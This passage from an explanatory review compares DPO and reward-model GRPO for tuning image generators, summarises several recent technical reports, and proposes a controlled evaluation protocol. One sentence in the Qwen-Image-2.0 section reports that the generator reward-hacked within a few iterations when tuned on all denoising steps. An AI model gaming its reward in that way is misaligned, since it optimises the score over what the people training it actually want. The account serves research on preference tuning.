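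The scorer's labels may be wrong on the new prompts, and how much this matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose a human rater picks the majority's favourite 78% of the time and a scorer does so 65% of the time. Counting each correct label as +1 and each wrong one as −1 gives averages of 0.56 and 0.30. If the errors are random, the scorer needs about 4.6 times as many labels to identify the favourite with the same confidence. Using the scorer would still be cheaper, since Karthik and colleagues estimated that their scorer-labelled data cost about 1/250 as much as collecting Pick-a-Pic.

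Systematic errors don't average out, however many labels there are. The quality of a reward model's labels depends on the prompts. On GenEval's prompts, selecting images with the reward models raised accuracy by four to six points, so most of their useful labels must have been right. But when prompts asked for deliberately unattractive images, HPSv3 chose the wrong image more often than the right one.

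A generator tuned directly on a fixed set of pairs also has to extrapolate to new prompts, and it does so through its shared weights, without any check. In Kang and colleagues' tests, implicit rewards ranked the preferred image higher in only 48% to 60% of held-out pairs. With an explicit scorer, researchers can at least measure how accurate its labels are on a new kind of prompt before training on them.

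Relabelling also works with different loss functions. A scorer can label new pairs for DPO just as it can score images for GRPO. Cai and colleagues did something similar, despite their criticism of reward models. Because human annotation was expensive, they simulated human preferences in one version of their super-resolution experiments with the sum of eight automatic quality measures.

### What recent image models use

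Several developers combine the two routes. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes relatively large-scale direct preference optimisation (DPO), followed by a smaller GRPO stage. For the DPO stage, annotators picked the best and worst of several images for a prompt, though a good reference image could serve as the winner if one was available. The report gives computational efficiency as a reason for using DPO at scale. The two stages together raised the GenEval score from 0.87 to 0.91, but the report doesn't separate their contributions.

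*HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* describes a longer sequence of training stages. DPO comes first, mainly to remove distorted shapes and other visible flaws. MixGRPO then uses private reward models to improve prompt match, realism and looks. The next two stages are SRPO, which uses the gradient of the reward, and ReDA, which moves the generator's images towards a set of high-reward examples.

The division of prompts in *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) resembles the common account. The developers used broad, general prompts for DPO and a compact set of prompts about writing text for GRPO. They chose the narrower set to concentrate their budget on a known weakness of diffusion models, not because GRPO had failed on general prompts. It is also easy to check automatically whether the right words appear in an image.

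The next Qwen models used a reward-based method on a wide range of prompts. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes GRPO with separate reward models for looks, prompt match and portraits, and no stage of direct preference tuning. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, give the details. The training prompts covered categories such as portraits, landscapes and typography, each with its own reward weights. The developers kept a prompt only if the rewards for several of the untuned generator's images differed by more than a threshold, since a group of equally good or bad images teaches little. (This filter may also keep prompts on which the scorer is simply erratic.)

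Training on all 40 denoising steps led to reward hacking within a few iterations, so only some steps were used, mostly early ones with a lot of noise. Separate generators were trained for making and editing images, and then a single generator was trained to imitate both.

In an arena where users vote on pairs of images without knowing which model made them, the generator's Elo rating rose from 1115 to 1193, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 61% against its earlier version. The rating improved in all eight categories, most in 3D modelling and photorealism. This is strong evidence that reward-based tuning can work on open-ended prompts, although the final imitation stage may have contributed to the gain.

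Xu, Gao and colleagues also question whether pairs are the best kind of rating. They trained one reward model on pairs and another on scores from 1 to 5, and found that the one trained on scores led to better images with fewer flaws. They argue that scores measure how good each image is, which can't be learned from knowing only which of two images is better. Their evidence is sample pictures, and the annotators' instructions differed between the two data sets, so the rating format may not be the only cause. If the finding holds, it favours the reward-based route, because basic direct tuning can't use absolute scores.

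The new reward models also have some of the preferences auditors found in older ones. The portrait reward is designed to favour attractive faces, and better generalisation would spread that preference to more prompts.

*Seedream 4.0* (2025), from ByteDance, reports a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback after ordinary fine-tuning but doesn't describe the algorithm. That label doesn't show whether the developers used a reward model, because some reports, including Qwen-Image's, count DPO as reinforcement learning.

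Most of the human tests in these reports compare whole products, so they can't isolate the effect of the tuning method. The HunyuanImage developers generated one image per model for each of 1,000 prompts, without selecting the best results, and had more than 100 professional evaluators judge them. Their model's relative win rate was 14.1% against its predecessor but only 1.2% against Seedream 4.0. If relative win rate means wins minus losses, its standard error is probably two to three points, so the result against Seedream 4.0 is close to a tie.

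### An evaluation protocol

The following design would answer the questions that the existing comparisons leave open.

1. Train four versions of one generator. The first uses DPO on human pairs. The second uses DPO on the same images, with labels from a reward model trained on those human choices. (Train the reward model on half the pairs to label the other half, and vice versa, so that it can't just repeat choices it has memorised.) The third uses DPO on new images labelled by the reward model, and the fourth uses GRPO with that reward model. Each version differs from the one before in a single respect: the labels, then the images, then the training algorithm.

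2. Repeat this with training sets of, say, 50, 1,000 and 50,000 prompts, keeping the total number of images constant. If reward-based tuning really needs a small vocabulary, the third and fourth versions should fall behind as the number of prompts grows.

3. Test at increasing distances from the training prompts: familiar objects in new combinations, then new objects, then users' own prompts from another source. Remove near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues, for example, treated "a photo of A and B" and "a photo of B and A" as the same prompt.

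4. Give every version the same starting noise, sampler and guidance, and show the first image it makes.

5. Include the untuned generator, a version trained only on the winners, a version trained on random labels and the best of four untuned images. A method that can't beat these controls hasn't shown that it learned much from the preferences.

6. Spend the same effort on choosing each method's settings, using prompts that appear in neither training nor testing. Train each version at least three times, and save checkpoints along the way, so that the methods can be compared at equal in-domain gains.

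7. Use automatic scorers only as a secondary measure, and choose ones that learned from other ratings. Have people make the main comparison between the tuned versions without knowing which is which, and ask about prompt match and looks separately. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability takes about 800 independent comparisons, preferably on 800 different prompts.
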